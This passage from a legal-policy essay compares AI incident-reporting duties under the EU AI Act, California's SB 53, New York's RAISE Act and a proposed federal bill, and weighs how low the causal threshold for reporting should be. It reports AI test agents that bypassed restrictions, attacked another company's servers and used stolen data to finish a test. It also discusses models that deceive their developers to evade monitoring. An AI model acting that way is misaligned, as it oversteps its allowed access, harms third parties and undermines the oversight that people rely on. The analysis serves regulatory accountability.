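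*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to comply. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, explains that a developer must describe the chain of events that led directly or indirectly to the harm and analyse the root cause, including the outputs involved, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. For a death or a disruption of infrastructure, a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to require a report. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that signatories must look for incidents in news reports, research papers and databases.

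The code also gives signatories five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's *weights*, the numbers produced by training that make the model work. Such a theft may not hurt anyone for months, or ever. A signatory that follows the code would still report it, although it does not obviously fit any of the act's four kinds of harm.

This mismatch mattered when OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack, but commentators disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) considers the question open, because the attack arguably caused none of the four kinds of harm. It notes that the Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity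 breaches as serious incidents but are not binding.

Perhaps the best argument for a duty to report is that the agents got into private data. EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so if any of the data was personal, the attack may have involved a breach of the laws that protect such rights. This argument would not apply to an attack that reached only computer code, even if the agents had behaved the same way. Fischer and Presta observe that most of the reported attacks by AI agents did not expose personal data.

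OpenAI could also have relied on the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which excludes testing in real-world conditions. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased model, but some were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, so the exemption could not cover all of them. If OpenAI had tested only the unreleased model, its argument would have been stronger, but one could still object that breaking into another company's servers is no longer a laboratory test. The code supports this objection because its reporting commitments cover a model's whole life cycle.

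Regulators' right to hear about such an attack should not depend on which data the agents happened to find or which models were in the test. Disputes have already arisen over other incidents. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" incident, named after an open-source software repository, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient.

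### California's "materially contribute"

SB 53 applies to developers of *frontier models*, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
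- Harm results from a "catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's activities will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a frontier model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

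The overdose is far below this threshold. A shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge, which killed eight people, is also far below it, even if a chatbot's answers were necessary for the shooting.

The act does not define "materially contribute", but the phrase is probably looser than the but-for test. One of ten polluters can contribute materially to the damage even if any six would have been enough to cause it. The words "results in" and "causing", which apply to stolen weights and loss of control, may be stricter. In *Burrage*, the US Supreme Court read "results from" as requiring that the death would not have happened without the drug. A California court need not read a reporting law in the same way as a federal criminal statute, but a developer could argue that it should. If the court agreed, the act would set a stricter causal test for stolen weights and loss of control, where early warning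 is particularly valuable.

The harm requirement was a political compromise. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists several changes made to satisfy the bill's opponents, including one that limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. Deception is the only remaining reporting trigger that doesn't require harm.

It was therefore the only one that could have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena (2026) go through its conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen information. This might count as deception, or the agents might simply have used every available means to finish the task. Another condition, that the test was not designed to bring out the behavior, was arguably met, because OpenAI had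 designed it to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest condition to show, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. California officials said the incident fell below the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot tell whether a model deceived it, or whether an event points to a greater danger, without the investigation that a report is supposed to start. This is a serious fault in the trigger, because a developer may avoid the duty to report by not investigating thoroughly.

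### Information that anyone could find

Under SB 53, a risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information that people could get, in "substantially similar form", from a public source other than a foundation model (the act's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model). The idea is that a model's output is not necessary for a harm if people could have got the same information elsewhere.

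The exclusion is a simplified but-for test, because it depends only on whether the information was publicly accessible. In the toxic gas case, the full test depended on whether the user would have searched, found the information and acted in the same way without the output. The exclusion can therefore cover an output that was necessary for a harm, since many people would never have found the information themselves, even if it was available in a library.

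This simpler rule is easier to apply, because a developer can check what is in textbooks and on the web but can hardly prove what a stranger would have done without its model. The rule also avoids treating ordinary chemistry lessons as catastrophic risks and focuses attention on what models add to existing dangers. If a terrorist could have copied the same instructions from a public website, a report about the model would be little help in preventing the next attack.

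Critics can reply that access to information is seldom the main obstacle. A model can gather facts from fifty papers, put them in order, correct a reader's mistakes and answer follow-up questions. Each fact may be public even though no public source combines them all. Courts could, and should, read "substantially similar form" to distinguish a tailored set of instructions from fifty scattered papers. Otherwise, the exclusion would cover the kind of help that makes a capable model dangerous.

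The exclusion sensibly does not count other foundation models as public sources. Otherwise, two developers whose models both gave out the same dangerous instructions could each claim the exclusion by citing the other's model, just as Ana and Ben could each say that the other's order would have injured the patient. The exclusion also covers only information, so a developer could not use it for an agent that carries out a cyberattack itself.

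### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act originally dealt with human decisions more explicitly. Under the version the legislature passed in June 2025, a harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" counted as resulting from a developer's activities only if three conditions held. The activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct had to be a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer had to have been able to prevent or reduce the harm by reasonable means.

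That clause resembles the risk rule in tort law, under which a later crime does not excuse a party that should have guarded against it. It makes some sense in a lawsuit, where both sides have months to gather evidence. In a reporting law, the clause would have let a developer not report a massacre if it privately decided that the killer's conduct was improbable. The final version dropped the clause and follows California's definition, so a developer now has to assess material contribution rather than whether a free human act broke the causal link.

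The earlier New York version also covered the theft of a model's weights even when nobody was hurt, if the theft gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final version, like California's, covers such theft only if it causes death or injury. Arnold and Llerena argue that theft and loss of control should be reportable even when they cause no harm.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act in Congress on 23 July 2026, with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The bill had not become law by the end of November, when Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal statute clearly required companies to report escapes by their AI agents. If Congress passes a reporting rule at least as strict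 as California's, SB 53 allows the state to accept compliance with the federal rule instead.

### How low should the causal threshold be?

The main argument for a low threshold is that harm is a late warning. Suppose, as before, that a dosing model gets 1 dose in 1,000 wrong, nurses enter 90% of the wrong doses, the pharmacy check is off on 1 day in 100, and a tenfold dose injures 30 patients in 100. Out of a million orders:

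| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| The model suggests a wrong dose | 1,000 |
| A nurse enters it | 900 |
| The check blocks it | 891 |
| It reaches a patient | 9 |
| It injures the patient | About 3 |

If the law required reporting only when harm occurs, the authorities would hear about three cases. On average, the check would block about 330 wrong doses before the first injury, and any of those could reveal the fault. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to such near misses, and to incidents during training, testing and internal use.

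A law aimed at prevention also has reason to consider more than whether an AI's output was necessary for a harm. An authority trying to stop the next accident cares mainly about the probability of sufficiency, the chance that the same kind of output would cause harm elsewhere. Stolen model weights matter for a similar reason, because they could lead to harm even though none has occurred yet.

The figures in the table also support the case against a low threshold. A duty to report every wrong entry would produce 900 reports about one defect, and an agency with a small staff might overlook a report of a more dangerous defect among them. The draft guidance on Article 73 gives a similar reason for reading the category of fundamental rights narrowly, since authorities would otherwise receive many reports that require no action.

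Better reporting rules can reduce this problem. Under the EU's code, developers can group similar incidents and should report patterns connected to a serious incident, including totals of near misses. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a law can cover many kinds of event if it requires little information about most of them. SB 53 already requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. A brief notice about a pattern of wrong doses would take a developer an hour or two to write, and an authority could ask for more detail if the pattern looked dangerous.

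Developers also fear that a report will be treated as a confession. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts that this principle will hold in practice. The causal wording gives grounds for the fear, because a developer that reports an overdose under Article 73 in effect concedes that the patient would probably have been unharmed without its model's error. This is close to the factual causation the patient would have to prove in court, though it does not establish that the developer was careless.

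A lower reporting threshold would make a report less damaging as evidence against the developer who files it. If a law requires a report whenever an output *may* have contributed to a harm, the developer concedes very little by filing one. Under a stricter test, developers report only outputs they believe were necessary for the harm, so each report becomes evidence against them.

Wording alone will not reassure a company's lawyers, so GovAI proposes testing safe harbours that would protect developers who report early and candidly. SB 53 keeps reports from journalists and competitors by exempting them from California's public records law, but this exemption does not bar their use as evidence. A legislature could go further and bar the use of reports in lawsuits over the same incident, as American law does with the NTSB's accident reports. The injured patient would lose little as long as she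 could still obtain the logs and test results behind the report.
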